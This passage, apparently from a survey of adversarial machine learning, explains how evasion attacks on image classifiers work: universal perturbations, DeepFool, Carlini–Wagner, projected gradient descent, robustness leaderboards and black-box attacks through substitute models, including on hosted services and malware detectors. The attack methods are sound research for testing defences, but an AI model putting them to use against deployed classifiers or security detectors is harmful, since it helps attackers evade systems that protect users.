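Melis and colleagues avoided the newer usage because of this confusion. They called an attack "error-specific" if the attacker wants a particular wrong label and "error-generic" if any wrong label will do. Biggio and Roli, who were among the co-authors, then put both distinctions into one scheme. "Attack specificity" kept the older meaning and covers which samples or users the attacker wants the model to get wrong. "Error specificity" covers which wrong label the attacker wants. Each can vary without the other, as in these attacks on a face recognition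 system:

| | Error-specific | Error-generic |
|---|---|---|
| **Targeted** | An intruder gets the system to recognise them as one particular employee | A wanted person gets the system to take them for anyone else |
| **Indiscriminate** | A saboteur gets the system to recognise every visitor as the same employee | A saboteur gets the system to misidentify as many people as possible |

The scheme removes the ambiguity, but the newer usage continued, and Carlini and colleagues still used "targeted" for the choice of label in their 2019 guidelines. They pointed out that the defender of a malware detector may care about only one error, classifying a malicious program as harmless. In that case the two kinds of error specificity are the same, and the only remaining question is the older one of whose files the attacker wants to get through.

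### Universal perturbations

The attacks described so far compute a new perturbation for each image. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for a single perturbation v that changes the label of most images when added to them. They set two conditions:

‖v‖_p ≤ ξ

P(C(x + v) ≠ C(x)) ≥ 1 − δ

In the first condition, ξ is the largest permitted size, which they measured either by Euclidean length or by the largest change to any pixel value. The second is the share of images whose label must change, and here δ is the share that the attacker can afford to miss. The algorithm builds v from a set of sample images:

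1. Start with v = 0.
2. Take the next image and add v. If the label changes, move on to the next image.
3. If the label stays the same, use an ordinary untargeted attack to find the smallest extra change that alters it, and add that change to v.
4. If v is now too large, replace it with the nearest perturbation within the limit. When the limit applies to each pixel value, this means cutting every larger change back to ξ.
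5. Go through the images again until v changes the labels of a large enough share of them.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues ran the algorithm on 10,000 ImageNet training images, with no pixel value allowed to change by more than 10 out of 255. They then added the resulting perturbation to 50,000 images the algorithm had not used. The share whose label changed, which they called the fooling ratio, ranged from 77.8% to 93.7% across six networks. A perturbation computed from only 500 images, fewer than one per class, still changed the labels of more than 30% of new images on GoogLeNet, one of the six.

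The perturbations also worked on networks other than the one used to compute them. For each pair of different networks, the fooling ratio was between 39.2% and 74.0%. The most transferable perturbation was computed on VGG-16 and changed the labels of at least 55% of images on every other network. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues called such perturbations "doubly universal" because they work on new images and on new networks. These two properties are separate, since an ordinary adversarial example may fool several networks even though its perturbation works on only one image.

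This attack takes much less computation, because the attacker computes v once and then adds it to each image without calculating any gradients. Training on images that contain such perturbations gave limited protection. After Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues retrained the most vulnerable network this way, a newly computed perturbation still had a fooling ratio of 76.2%, down from 93.7%.

"Universal" describes how many inputs one perturbation works on, not the attacker's goal, although it is sometimes listed alongside "targeted" and "untargeted". *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* (2021) treats universality as the extra constraint that the perturbation must not depend on the input. An attacker can add this constraint to either goal. The 2016 algorithm for finding universal perturbations is untargeted, while the 2021 paper studies targeted ones, which push inputs towards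 a chosen label. Adversarial patches, printable stickers that push almost any scene towards one label, are also universal and targeted.

In practice, the distinction between targeted and untargeted attacks is less sharp for universal perturbations than for ordinary ones. The 2016 algorithm does not target a particular label, yet the networks assigned most of the altered images to a few "dominant" labels. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suspected that these labels occupy large regions of image space, which would make them easy to reach from many different images.

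An attack can be indiscriminate without being universal, as when a researcher alters each image in a test set separately instead of using one perturbation for all of them. A single perturbation can also work on many inputs and still target one user, for example if it works on every photograph of that person.

### Fooling images

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, made images that look like static or abstract patterns to people but that a network confidently assigns to a familiar class. They mostly used an evolutionary algorithm, which keeps the highest-scoring image found so far for each class. At each step it randomly alters one of these images and runs the network on the result. The new image replaces the current best for any class in which it scores higher. The algorithm therefore targets every class at once and doesn't need a photograph to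 start from.

On MNIST, for each of the ten digits, every run took fewer than 50 generations to produce unrecognisable images that the network classified as that digit with at least 99.99% confidence. ImageNet was harder. When the algorithm altered pixels independently, the median confidence after 20,000 generations was only 21.59%, although 45 of the 1,000 classes had an image that scored 99% or more. When it evolved formulas that draw regular patterns, the median reached 88.11% after 5,000 generations. The patterns often contained a feature of the class, such as the red stitching of a baseball on a white background.

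Papernot and colleagues classified fooling images as targeted misclassification because these images have a target class but no source class. Later papers merged this goal with source/target misclassification, which left fooling images without a clear category. They have no original label for an untargeted attack to change and no original image from which to measure a perturbation.

Fooling images are striking because of the network's confidence, which the division into targeted and untargeted attacks ignores. The wrong label itself is not really the problem, since a network trained on digits has only ten possible answers and has to give one even for static. Carlini and Wagner found that, without any attack, their MNIST network classified an entirely black image as a 1 and an entirely white one as an 8.

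Carlini and Wagner also required an adversarial example to be close to a valid input. They noted that, strictly speaking, this definition excluded voice commands that a speech recogniser can transcribe but that do not sound like speech to people. It excludes most fooling images for the same reason.

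## Classifying attacks by the size of the change

If an adversarial example must be close to a valid input, researchers need a way to measure how close it is. Most papers of the period used an Lp norm of the perturbation. For a perturbation δ with n values, Carlini and Wagner gave the general formula:

‖δ‖_p = (|δ₁|^p + |δ₂|^p + … + |δₙ|^p)^(1/p)

Nearly all attacks on images used one of three versions:

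- L0 is the number of values that changed, however large each change is. Papernot and colleagues argued for this measure.
- L2 is the Euclidean length, which Szegedy and colleagues used in the first paper on adversarial images.
- L-infinity is the largest change to any single value. It puts the same limit on every pixel but lets the attacker change all of them. According to Carlini and Wagner, Goodfellow and colleagues considered it the best of the three.

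Which of two changes is smaller can depend on the norm. An MNIST image has 784 pixels with values from 0 to 1. If one attacker changes every pixel by 0.25 and another flips 31 pixels from black to white, the first change is smaller in the L∞ norm (0.25 against 1), but the second is smaller in the L2 norm (about 5.6 against 7) and in L0, the number of pixels changed (31 against 784).

| | L0 | L2 | L-infinity |
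|---|---|---|---|
| All 784 pixels change by 0.25 | 784 | 7.0 | 0.25 |
| 31 pixels flip completely | 31 | 5.6 | 1 |

The flipped pixels are the smaller change by L0 and L2 but the larger by L-infinity. An L-infinity limit of 0.3 would allow the faint change and rule out the flips, while an L0 limit of 100 pixels would do the opposite. A defence can therefore be strong under one norm and weak under another. None of the norms closely matches how visible a change is to people. *The Efficacy of SHIELD under Different Threat Models* (2019) shows two perturbations with the same L-infinity size, of which the one with the smaller L2 size is easier to see.

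Papers also measure changes in different units. Carlini and Wagner put pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1, while others use 0 to 255, so a limit of 8 in one paper is 0.031 in another. In colour images, Carlini and Wagner count a pixel once even if all three of its colour values change, but Papernot and colleagues count each colour value separately in their L0 attack.

### Changing as few pixels as possible

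Papernot and colleagues designed their attack to change few input features, which they thought would suit inputs such as malware that are harder to alter than images. It is known as the saliency-map attack, because it ranks pixels by how much they would help the attacker. For a target label t, it works as follows:

1. Calculate how fast the score of each class rises or falls as each pixel gets brighter.
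2. For every pair of pixels, add up their effects on the score of t, and call the sum α. Add up their effects on the scores of all the other classes, and call that sum β.
3. Among the pairs with positive α and negative β, choose the one with the largest value of −α·β.
4. Set both pixels to full brightness and remove them from the search.
5. Repeat until the network outputs t or the number of changed pixels reaches the limit.

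The attack uses pairs because few single pixels both raise the target's score and lower the others. In Papernot and colleagues' example, one pixel raises the target's score by 5 but also raises the other scores by 0.1. A second pixel lowers the other scores by 6 but also lowers the target's by 0.5. Neither pixel qualifies alone, but together they raise the target's score by 4.5 (α = 4.5) and lower the other scores by 5.9 (β = −5.9).

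The attack's success rate on MNIST was 97.10% with two further sets of 10,000 digits included. Successful attempts changed an average of 4.02% of the pixels, or about 32 of 784. A version that instead darkened pixels succeeded 64.7% of the time.

Papernot and colleagues also tested how many pixels they could change before people misread the digits. Participants recruited online named the right digit for 95.3% of unaltered images and about 90% of images with up to 14.29% of their pixels changed. When more pixels were changed, they named the right digit for only 71% of images. These results give some support to the 14.5% limit in the main experiments, but only for small images of digits.

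Searching through pairs of pixels is slow for large images. Carlini and Wagner calculated that each step would take about 2³⁶ (roughly 69 billion) operations on their ImageNet network, and recorded the attack as failing there.

### Finding the shortest perturbation

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, started from a case with an exact answer. A linear classifier with two classes computes f(x) = w·x + b and chooses the class from the sign of the result. Its boundary is flat, so the shortest way across is a straight line at right angles to it:

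r = −(f(x) / ‖w‖₂²)·w

The length of this perturbation is |f(x)| / ‖w‖₂. If the score is 2 and the weights have length 4, the boundary is 0.5 away.

A deep network has curved boundaries and many classes. DeepFool treats the network as linear around the current image, calculates the distance to the boundary of each other class, and moves to the nearest one. It repeats this with a new linear approximation at each point until the label changes, which usually takes fewer than three rounds. Finally, it lengthens the whole perturbation by 2%, because the search tends to stop exactly on the boundary.

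For GoogLeNet, the average DeepFool perturbation was 0.19% of the length of the image vector. The fast gradient sign method needed a perturbation of 4.7% to fool the network on 90% of images. On MNIST, DeepFool found slightly shorter perturbations than L-BFGS and took about a tenth of a second per image, while L-BFGS took more than four seconds.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues argued that testing a defence with a poor attack gives misleading results. They trained a CIFAR-10 network further on fast gradient sign examples, then measured its robustness with both the fast gradient sign method and DeepFool. The fast gradient sign method overstated the benefit of the training and missed an initial loss of robustness that DeepFool detected.

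DeepFool does not guarantee the shortest perturbation either. Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack found untargeted perturbations with an average length of 1.36 on MNIST, compared with 2.11 for DeepFool. On CIFAR-10 the averages were 0.17 and 0.85. Any measured minimum is an upper limit on the true minimum, and a better attack may lower that limit.

### The Carlini–Wagner attack

Carlini and Wagner built their attack to test a defence called defensive distillation. Like Szegedy and colleagues, they replaced the condition on the label with a penalty:

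minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c·f(x + δ)

Here f is zero or less only when the network outputs the target label t. The number c multiplies the penalty, so the smallest c that works generally gives the shortest perturbation. The attack finds this c by repeatedly narrowing the range of possible values.

Much of the attack's strength comes from the choice of f. Carlini and Wagner compared seven candidates, and the best one used the raw scores, or logits, Z:

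f(x′) = max(max_{i≠t} Z_i(x′) − Z_t(x′), −κ)

The penalty is the gap between the highest score among the other classes and the score of the target class. With κ = 0, it stops falling once the two scores are equal. With a larger κ, the attack continues until the target's score is higher by κ, so the network makes the mistake with more confidence.

With κ = 0, the same formula reached a randomly chosen label in every attempt on MNIST when applied to logits, but in only 44% of attempts when applied to probabilities. Carlini and Wagner attributed the problems with some other probability-based losses to their gradients. Near the original image the gradient was only about one millionth, so c had to be very large for the search to make any progress. Near the adversarial example the gradient was about a half, and the same c outweighed the term that keeps the perturbation small. Logits change at a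 much steadier rate between the two, so one value of c can work for the whole search.

The pixels must also stay between 0 and 1. Carlini and Wagner ensured this with a change of variables:

x + δ = ½(tanh(w) + 1)

The tanh function lies between −1 and 1, so the right-hand side is a valid pixel value for any w. The attack can then search over w with an ordinary gradient method, without clipping pixels back into range. At the end it rounds each pixel to one of the 256 brightness levels of an image file. Earlier papers had mostly ignored rounding, which hardly matters for large perturbations but can undo very small ones.

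Carlini and Wagner adapted their L2 attack to the L0 and L∞ norms. For L0, they first run the L2 attack with every pixel free to change, then restore the pixel that contributes least to the result. They repeat this with the remaining pixels until the attack fails. On MNIST, with a random target label, this changed 16 pixels on average, compared with 45 for the better of two versions of the saliency-map attack.

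L-infinity causes a different problem because it penalises only the largest change. If two pixels have nearly equal changes, the search alternates between them, reducing one while the other grows. Carlini and Wagner therefore penalised every change above a threshold and gradually lowered the threshold. On ImageNet, reaching the easiest wrong label took a change of only 0.004 per pixel, about one brightness level.

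### Projected gradient descent

The standard L-infinity attack starts from a fixed limit, the perturbation budget ε, and looks for the most damaging perturbation within it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used projected gradient descent:

1. Start from a random point within ε of the original image.
2. Move every pixel by a small step α in the direction that increases the training loss.
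3. Cut back any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.

Written as a formula, each step is

x_{t+1} = Π(x_t + α·sign(∇ₓL(θ, x_t, y)))

where L is the training loss, θ the network's parameters, y the correct label, and Π the cutting back in step 3. The fast gradient sign method is a single step of this kind with α = ε and no random start. The repeated version was not entirely new. Biggio and Roli point out that security researchers had already used projected gradients against other classifiers, including in the 2013 attack on PDF detectors.

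Mądry and colleagues put the attack and the defence into one expression:

min_θ E[ max_{‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε} L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

E is the average over images and their labels. The attacker solves the inner maximisation by finding the allowed perturbation with the highest loss, and the defender solves the outer minimisation by choosing parameters that keep that loss low. In practice, the defender attacks each batch of training images with projected gradient descent and trains the network on the perturbed images.

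If the highest loss that any allowed perturbation can cause were small for every image, no allowed perturbation could fool the network. Projected gradient descent only approximates that maximum, so Mądry and colleagues checked how much it might miss. They ran it from 100,000 random starting points for each of five images from MNIST and five from CIFAR-10. The final losses were tightly clustered, with no extreme outliers. The team conjectured that a network that resists this attack will resist any attack that relies only on gradients, but acknowledged that rare perturbations with much higher loss could exist.

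They set ε at 0.3 for MNIST and at 8 on the 0–255 scale for CIFAR-10. The table gives the trained networks' accuracy on unaltered images and under attack.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| Fast gradient sign method | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| Strongest projected gradient attack | 89.3% | 45.8% |

The strongest MNIST attack took 100 steps from each of 20 starting points, while the CIFAR-10 attack took 20 steps. Training for robustness lowered accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images by about eight percentage points, from the 95.2% that the same architecture reached with ordinary training. This training also needed large networks, because very small ones learned to give the same answer for every image.

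The limit on the change can also be set too high for a test to be meaningful. Mądry and colleagues pointed out that Shaham, Yamada and Negahban had reported 70% accuracy on MNIST at ε = 0.7. An attacker who can change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn every image into the same uniform grey, so no classifier could tell the original digits apart. The 70% accuracy therefore showed only that the attack used in the test, the fast gradient sign method, was too weak.

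### The smallest perturbation or the most damaging one

DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack search for the smallest perturbation that changes the model's classification, as Szegedy and colleagues did. Projected gradient descent instead searches for the most damaging perturbation within a fixed size limit, as Biggio and colleagues had done in 2013.

Biggio and Roli consider it a misconception that adversarial examples should be minimally perturbed. In their view, minimal perturbations measure a model's sensitivity, which Szegedy and colleagues wanted to study. They argue that a security test should assume an attacker who uses all the change allowed to make the model as confident as possible in the wrong answer. For example, a spammer who can change 30 words has no reason to stop at 12 if further changes make delivery more likely.

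An average minimum can also obscure how many images are vulnerable to small perturbations. Suppose one classifier needs a perturbation of length 1.0 for every image, while another needs 0.2 for half the images and 1.8 for the rest. Both averages are 1.0. An attacker limited to perturbations of length 0.5 fools the first classifier on no images and the second on half of them. If the limit is 1.5, the attacker fools the first on every image and the second still on only half.

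Biggio and Roli instead recommend a security evaluation curve, which plots a model's performance against the strength of the attack. For evasion attacks, strength usually means the largest perturbation allowed. The curve starts at the model's accuracy without an attack, and its slope shows how quickly performance falls as the attack gets stronger. The model with the highest initial accuracy may be among the first to fail. If the attack used in the test is strong enough, the curve also gives an upper bound on the damage at each perturbation limit, which an average distance does not provide.

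The method came from security research. Biggio and colleagues noted in 2014 that most earlier evaluations in that field had used procedures improvised for one application and one attack. *Randomized Prediction Games for Adversarial Machine Learning* (2016) applied the method to spam, PDF files and handwritten digits, plotting the share of malicious samples caught, at a 1% false-alarm rate, against the amount of manipulation. The paper described digits as not a proper adversarial task, but included them because readers could see what the attack had done.

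The case against minimal perturbations is strongest when researchers report only an average. If they know the smallest working perturbation for each image, they can plot accuracy against the perturbation budget ε, because accuracy at each ε is the share of images that need a larger perturbation. Scionis, Melis and colleagues, including Biggio and Roli, do this with a set of minimum-norm attacks in *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026). The point about confidence still holds, because a minimally perturbed image lies almost on the decision boundary and a slightly different model may classify it correctly. Biggio and Roli also note that several defences proposed against minimal perturbations failed against more confident attacks.

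### From a fixed budget to a leaderboard

With a fixed budget, researchers can measure robustness as a single percentage, robust accuracy, which is the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly under attack. Research groups can compare defences directly if they use the same dataset, norm and ε. A stronger attack can only lower the figure, so later researchers can correct an overestimate without changing the test. Mądry and colleagues encouraged such corrections by releasing their networks and inviting others to attack them.

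Their CIFAR-10 budget, now usually written 8/255, became the standard for RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defences. RobustBench tests each entry with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that includes two versions of projected gradient descent. It also accepts results from attacks designed for a particular defence, and aims to list the lowest accuracy anyone has found. It restricts entries that behave randomly or run an optimisation each time they classify an image, because such defences often make gradients harder to use without making the model much more robust.

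In July 2026, Scionis and colleagues ran AutoAttack on 20 CIFAR-10 defences, using 1,000 test images. The best two kept 67.8% accuracy against changes of up to 8/255, or eight brightness levels per pixel. The test did not cover the whole leaderboard, and the record is higher. Carlini's *Initial Query* reproduces a copy of the leaderboard from about 2024, in which the top model had a robust accuracy of 71.07%. That model classified 93.27% of unaltered images correctly and had trained on 50 million extra synthetic images, about 800 times as many images as CIFAR-10 contains. Its robust accuracy was much higher than the 45.8% of 2017, even though AutoAttack is a harder test. But it still misclassified more than a quarter of the images under attack.

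Scionis and colleagues found that the ranking of defences depends heavily on the chosen budget. When they varied the L2 budget on CIFAR-10, 17 of the 20 defences moved by at least five places. Under L-infinity, they ranked a defence by Gowal and colleagues third at 8/255, with 66.5%, but first when they considered the whole curve. Testing at a single budget can also miss a sharp drop in accuracy, such as the one Mądry and colleagues found in their MNIST network just beyond ε = 0.3, the budget used in training.

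The choice of norm matters even more. The two defences that scored 67.8% under L-infinity scored only about 10% when Scionis and colleagues limited the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes, to 12. An L1 limit lets the attacker concentrate large changes on a few pixels, and training against small changes to every pixel gives little protection against this. A defence trained against L1 attacks ranked near the top under L0, L1 and L2 but near the bottom under L-infinity.

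## Transferability and attacks through a substitute model

The saliency-map attack, DeepFool, the Carlini–Wagner attack and projected gradient descent all use gradients of the target model, so the attacker needs that model's parameters. An attacker who lacks them can create adversarial examples using the gradients of a different model. This often works because adversarial examples made for one model tend to fool others, a property known as transferability.

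### The first evidence of transfer

Szegedy and colleagues measured transfer between six MNIST classifiers. Each row of their table names the classifier for which they made a set of adversarial examples, and each column names a classifier on which they tested the set. The cell gives the share of examples that the tested classifier got wrong. When the two classifiers are the same, the figure is always 100%. Here are three of the other cells, with the tested classifier's error rate on the unaltered digits for comparison:

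| Made for | Tested on | Error on adversarial examples | Error on unaltered digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavily restricted linear classifier | Moderately restricted linear classifier | 76.2% | 10% |
| Network with layers of 100 units | Network with layers of 200 units | 6.6% | 0% |
| Network with layers of 100 units | Heavily restricted linear classifier | 21.1% | 21.2% |

The last row shows no transfer, since the linear classifier made just as many mistakes without an attack. Transfer could also be much stronger in one direction than the other. Examples made for the 200-unit network fooled the 100-unit network 20.3% of the time, about three times the rate in the opposite direction.

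The heavily restricted linear classifier produced the most transferable examples, partly because fooling it took more than twice as much distortion as fooling the 100-unit network. The amount of distortion was not the only reason, because these examples fooled the 100-unit network 48.1% of the time, far more often than random noise about twice as large as the distortion.

Szegedy and colleagues also trained two networks with the same architecture on separate halves of MNIST. Examples made for one network raised the other's error rate only from 2.1% to 5.9%. Enlarging the perturbations from 0.06 to 0.1 per pixel raised it to 43%, compared with 2.7% for random noise of that size. An attacker who relies on transfer therefore has good reason to use a larger perturbation than the smallest one that works, as Biggio and Roli recommended for security tests.

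### Surrogates and the attacker's knowledge

Security researchers were already using transfer deliberately in 2013. In one version of their attack on PDF malware detectors, Biggio and colleagues assumed the attacker knows the features and the type of classifier, but not its parameters or training data. The attacker collects 100 PDF files, labels them using the target's output, and trains a substitute model, also called a surrogate, on the labeled files. The attacker then runs the gradient attack on the substitute and sends the altered files to the target.

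The substitute had only a fifth as much training data as the target, yet the files evaded detection almost as often as when the attacker knew everything about the target. Training the substitute on the true labels worked about as well as training it on the target's labels, because the target classified nearly all the files correctly.

The knowledge axis of the 2015 taxonomy by Papernot and colleagues has five levels, roughly from the strongest attacker to the weakest:

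- Training data and network: the attacker has the data, the training algorithm and the complete network.
- Network only: the attacker knows the structure of the network and all its weights, which is enough to calculate gradients. The saliency-map attack assumes this level.
- Training data only: the attacker can collect data from the same distribution as the training set, but does not know the network. A typical attack trains a common type of network on this data and attacks that instead.
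- Oracle: the attacker can submit any input and see the output. Papernot and colleagues compared this to a chosen-plaintext attack in cryptography, where a codebreaker picks messages and sees their encrypted versions.
- Samples: the attacker has a fixed set of inputs and outputs and cannot choose new ones. This corresponds to a known-plaintext attack, and Papernot and colleagues expected it to work only with a very large number of pairs.

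A single scale cannot capture every combination of attacker knowledge. For example, the attacker targeting the PDF detectors had both data from the right distribution and the target's outputs, and so fits two of the levels.

### Training a substitute by querying the target

An attacker who trains a model on independently collected data depends partly on luck for the examples to transfer, as Goodfellow pointed out in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018). Training the model to mimic the target lets the attacker improve the odds through effort. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, showed how to do this with few real images and only the target's labels:

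1. Collect a small starting set, such as ten images of each digit.
2. Choose a network design that suits the task.
3. Send the images to the target and record the label it gives each one.
4. Train the substitute on these images and labels.
5. Make a new image from each existing one by moving every pixel a small step in a direction to which the substitute is sensitive.
6. Add the new images to the set and repeat steps 3 to 5 several times.
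7. Make adversarial examples for the finished substitute and send them to the target.

Step 5 is called Jacobian-based augmentation, after the matrix of gradients of a network's outputs with respect to its inputs. If O(x) is the label that the target gives to x, F is the substitute and S_ρ is the set of images after ρ rounds, the next set is

S_{ρ+1} = S_ρ ∪ {x + λ·sign(∇ₓF_{O(x)}(x)) : x ∈ S_ρ}

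The gradient measures how the substitute's score for the target's label changes with each pixel, and λ is the step size, usually 0.1. These images help the substitute learn how the target behaves where its output is changing, which the attacker needs to know. Papernot and colleagues tried random noise instead, but the substitutes failed to learn from it.

Each round doubles the number of images, so 100 starting images require 800 queries after three rounds and 6,400 after six. To slow this growth, Papernot and colleagues let the set double for three rounds and then added only 400 randomly selected new images per round. Six rounds then take

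100 × 2³ + 400 × 3 = 2,000 queries

They also reversed the sign of λ every three rounds, because images that keep moving in one direction eventually reach the limits of the valid pixel range. In a test with nine rounds of augmentation, this raised the agreement between a deep substitute and a deep target from 78% to 89%.

A substitute can work even if it classifies poorly or copies the target inexactly. Papernot and colleagues contrasted their method with an attack that used 108,200 queries to recover the 2,225 parameters of a small network. Their substitutes had more than 100,000 parameters and needed only 2,000 queries, but were not guaranteed to match the target closely.

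They concluded that the substitute's design matters little, which their figures only partly support. With a perturbation budget of 0.4, the transfer rate to an MNIST network ranged from 43% to 76% across nine designs. The three designs without convolutional layers, which detect local patterns in an image, had the lowest rates. The differences narrowed at larger budgets.

### Attacks on hosted models

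Papernot and colleagues tested the attack on models hosted by three companies. The first, MetaMind, offered an online service that trained deep networks automatically. The researchers uploaded 50,000 MNIST digits, and MetaMind gave them access to a network that was 94.97% accurate, but did not reveal its design or parameters.

The researchers trained one substitute from 150 MNIST test images and another from 100 digits they had drawn with a laptop trackpad. The hand-drawn set doubled in each of six rounds to reach 6,400 images, and at the same rate the MNIST set would have grown to 9,600. They then used the fast gradient sign method, with a perturbation budget of 0.3, to make adversarial examples from each substitute. MetaMind's network misclassified 84.24% of the examples made with the first substitute and 78.72% of those made with the second.

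For the tests on Amazon and Google, the researchers again uploaded MNIST and had each service train a model on it. Both models were about 92% accurate. The researchers used two kinds of substitute, a deep network and a logistic regression model, which is a linear classifier that outputs probabilities. The table gives the share of adversarial examples that each hosted model misclassified, again with a budget of 0.3.

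| Queries | Amazon, deep substitute | Amazon, logistic substitute | Google, deep substitute | Google, logistic substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 87.44% | 96.19% | 84.50% | 88.94% |
| 2,000, with both refinements | 95.68% | 95.83% | 91.57% | 97.72% |
| 6,400 | 96.78% | 96.43% | 97.17% | 92.05% |

Amazon's documentation indicated that its model was itself a logistic regression, which helps explain why the simpler substitute did so well after 800 queries. Google did not disclose its method.

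These tests show that an attacker can fool a model without knowing its type or parameters. They are weaker evidence about commercial products, because the researchers chose an easy dataset and supplied the training data themselves. The budget was also large enough for people to notice the changes. On a harder task, recognising 43 kinds of traffic sign, the researchers attacked a network they had trained themselves. With the same budget, attacks using substitutes trained from 500 or 1,000 starting images fooled it 64% to 69% of the time.

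The attack also got past some defences that worked mainly by hiding the target's gradients, since the attacker uses the substitute's gradients instead.

### Transfer between different kinds of model

The attack did not require the target to be a deep network, since Amazon's model was not one. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, tested this systematically on MNIST with deep networks, logistic regression, support vector machines, decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers, which label an image according to the most similar training images.

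They first trained five models of each kind on separate sets of 10,000 digits. More than 94% of adversarial examples transferred between logistic regression models, and the lowest rate between deep networks was 49%. Transfer was weaker within the other three kinds.

Adversarial examples also transferred from one kind of model to another. The support vector machine misclassified 91.43% of the examples made for logistic regression, and the decision tree misclassified 87.42%. The deep network was the most robust, misclassifying at most 38.27% of any set of examples. A classifier that combined one model of each kind by vote still misclassified 44.14% of the examples made for logistic regression.

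Some of these rates are not directly comparable. The attack on decision trees changed images by about 1% on average, compared with 11.5% for the attacks on deep networks, logistic regression and support vector machines. Weak transfer from decision trees may therefore be due to smaller perturbations.

### Targeted examples and ensembles

Most of these experiments counted any wrong label as a success. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) also tested whether examples made to produce a chosen label in one network would produce the same label in another. They used 100 ImageNet photographs and five networks, three of which shared the ResNet design.

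Liu and colleagues found that untargeted examples transferred well between networks. When they made examples for one network with an optimisation attack, each of the other networks misclassified between 61% and 95% of them. Targeted examples always worked on the network they were made for, but other networks gave the chosen label in only 0% to 4% of cases, and larger perturbations did not improve this.

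Liu and colleagues then attacked several networks at once, reasoning that an image that fools many models is more likely to fool another. If J_i(x) is the probability that network i gives to the chosen label and α_i is the weight of that network, the attacker solves

minimise −log(Σ α_i J_i(x′)) + λ·d(x, x′)

The first term falls as the weighted average probability of the chosen label rises, and the second penalises distance from the original image x. In the experiments, λ was zero, which removed the penalty, but the search still stayed fairly close to x.

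They made examples for four of the networks and tested them on the fifth. The fifth network gave the chosen label to 38%, 43% or 46% of the images when it was a ResNet, 24% when it was VGG-16 and 11% when it was GoogLeNet. These images had an average distortion of about 30 brightness levels per pixel, compared with 23 for those made on a single network. The extra distortion is unlikely to explain the improvement, since more distortion had not helped the single-network attack. Untargeted attacks made on four networks needed less distortion, about 17 levels, and the fifth network classified at most 6% of the images correctly.

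To see why untargeted examples transfer so much better, Liu and colleagues mapped the labels that five networks gave to slightly altered versions of one photograph. The region of correctly labeled images had a similar boundary in all five networks, so an image that fell outside the region for one network usually did so for the others. Beyond that boundary, the networks gave different wrong labels.

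Liu and colleagues found that the gradients of different networks were almost at right angles. This conflicts with Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation that adversarial examples transfer because models learn similar weights. On MNIST, however, Papernot and colleagues had found a clear statistical correlation between the signs of a substitute's gradients and the target's. The two findings are compatible, because a statistical test can detect a weak alignment, and Papernot and colleagues' substitutes, unlike Liu and colleagues' networks, had been trained to imitate their target.

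Liu and colleagues also sent their images to Clarifai, a commercial image-labelling service whose model, training data and set of labels they did not know. Of the targeted examples made on four networks, 76% received labels unrelated to the original image and 18% received labels close to the target. For examples made on VGG-16 alone, the figures were 57% and 2%. The researchers judged by eye which labels were close to the target. For a photograph of rose hips altered to be labelled "stupa", a Buddhist monument, Clarifai returned "Buddha", "gold" and "temple".

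### How well transfer works now

Attacks have since become much more transferable. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, compared more than 100 attacks on 1,000 images, allowing each pixel to change by at most 16 brightness levels. When they made examples for a ResNet-50 with a basic iterated version of the fast gradient sign method, 36.5% fooled VGG-16 and 7.5% fooled a vision transformer, a newer type of network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. The best attack, which combines gradients from many transformed versions of the image, raised these rates to 98.8% and 90.6%.

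Targeted transfer from a single network is no longer rare. The strongest attack in one group of tests made VGG-16 output the chosen label for 80.5% of images and the vision transformer for 41.5%. Its perturbations were smaller than those that almost never transferred in tests by Liu and colleagues. But it succeeded less than 3% of the time against four of the five defended models. Wang and colleagues warn that progress is hard to judge from individual papers, because several newer attacks had been compared only with weak attacks and did no better than older ones.

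Larger ensembles also help. *Scaling Laws for Black box Adversarial Attacks* (2024) reports that the attack's loss on models outside the ensemble fell exponentially as the number of substitutes grew, although results for small ensembles depended heavily on which models they contained.

Benchmarks may still underestimate the threat to defended models. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) points out that the benchmarks used only undefended substitutes. When the attacker could also choose a defended substitute, the expected loss of accuracy was 3.73 times as large on CIFAR-10 and 2.15 times as large on ImageNet.

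### The changing meaning of "black-box"

The substitute attack made "black-box" a common description of attacks on deep networks, but researchers used the term for attackers with different knowledge. Papernot and colleagues' attacker could query the target thousands of times, and in the tests on hosted models the researchers also knew the target's exact training data. Liu and colleagues argued that their test on Clarifai was stricter because they did not know the training data or label set and did not use queries to build a substitute. But they had five fully trained ImageNet networks, while Papernot and colleagues' attacker started with as few as 100 images.

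Biggio and Roli's objection applies here too. They point out that even a black-box attacker knows the classifier's task and which changes could affect it. The task alone reveals a lot about the training data, since a network that tells animals apart must have learned from pictures of animals.

An attacker may find it harder to work out which changes could affect the classifier. Some malware detectors run a program and record its behavior. Adding code that never executes doesn't affect these detectors, so the attacker learns nothing from their output. Biggio and Roli therefore described even the "zero-knowledge" attacker as having an estimate of each component of the system.

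This objection matters more for malware than for images. Anyone attacking an image classifier knows that its inputs are pixels and can change them directly, but finding out which features a malware detector uses may be a large part of the attacker's work. Success against image classifiers is therefore weak evidence that an attacker could do as well against a malware detector with equally little information.

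Wang and colleagues now divide black-box attacks by what the attacker gets from the target: confidence scores, labels only, or nothing before submitting the finished example. Papernot and colleagues' attack does not fit neatly into these categories, since it uses the target's labels to train the substitute and then relies on transfer.

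## Attacks that query the model for scores or labels

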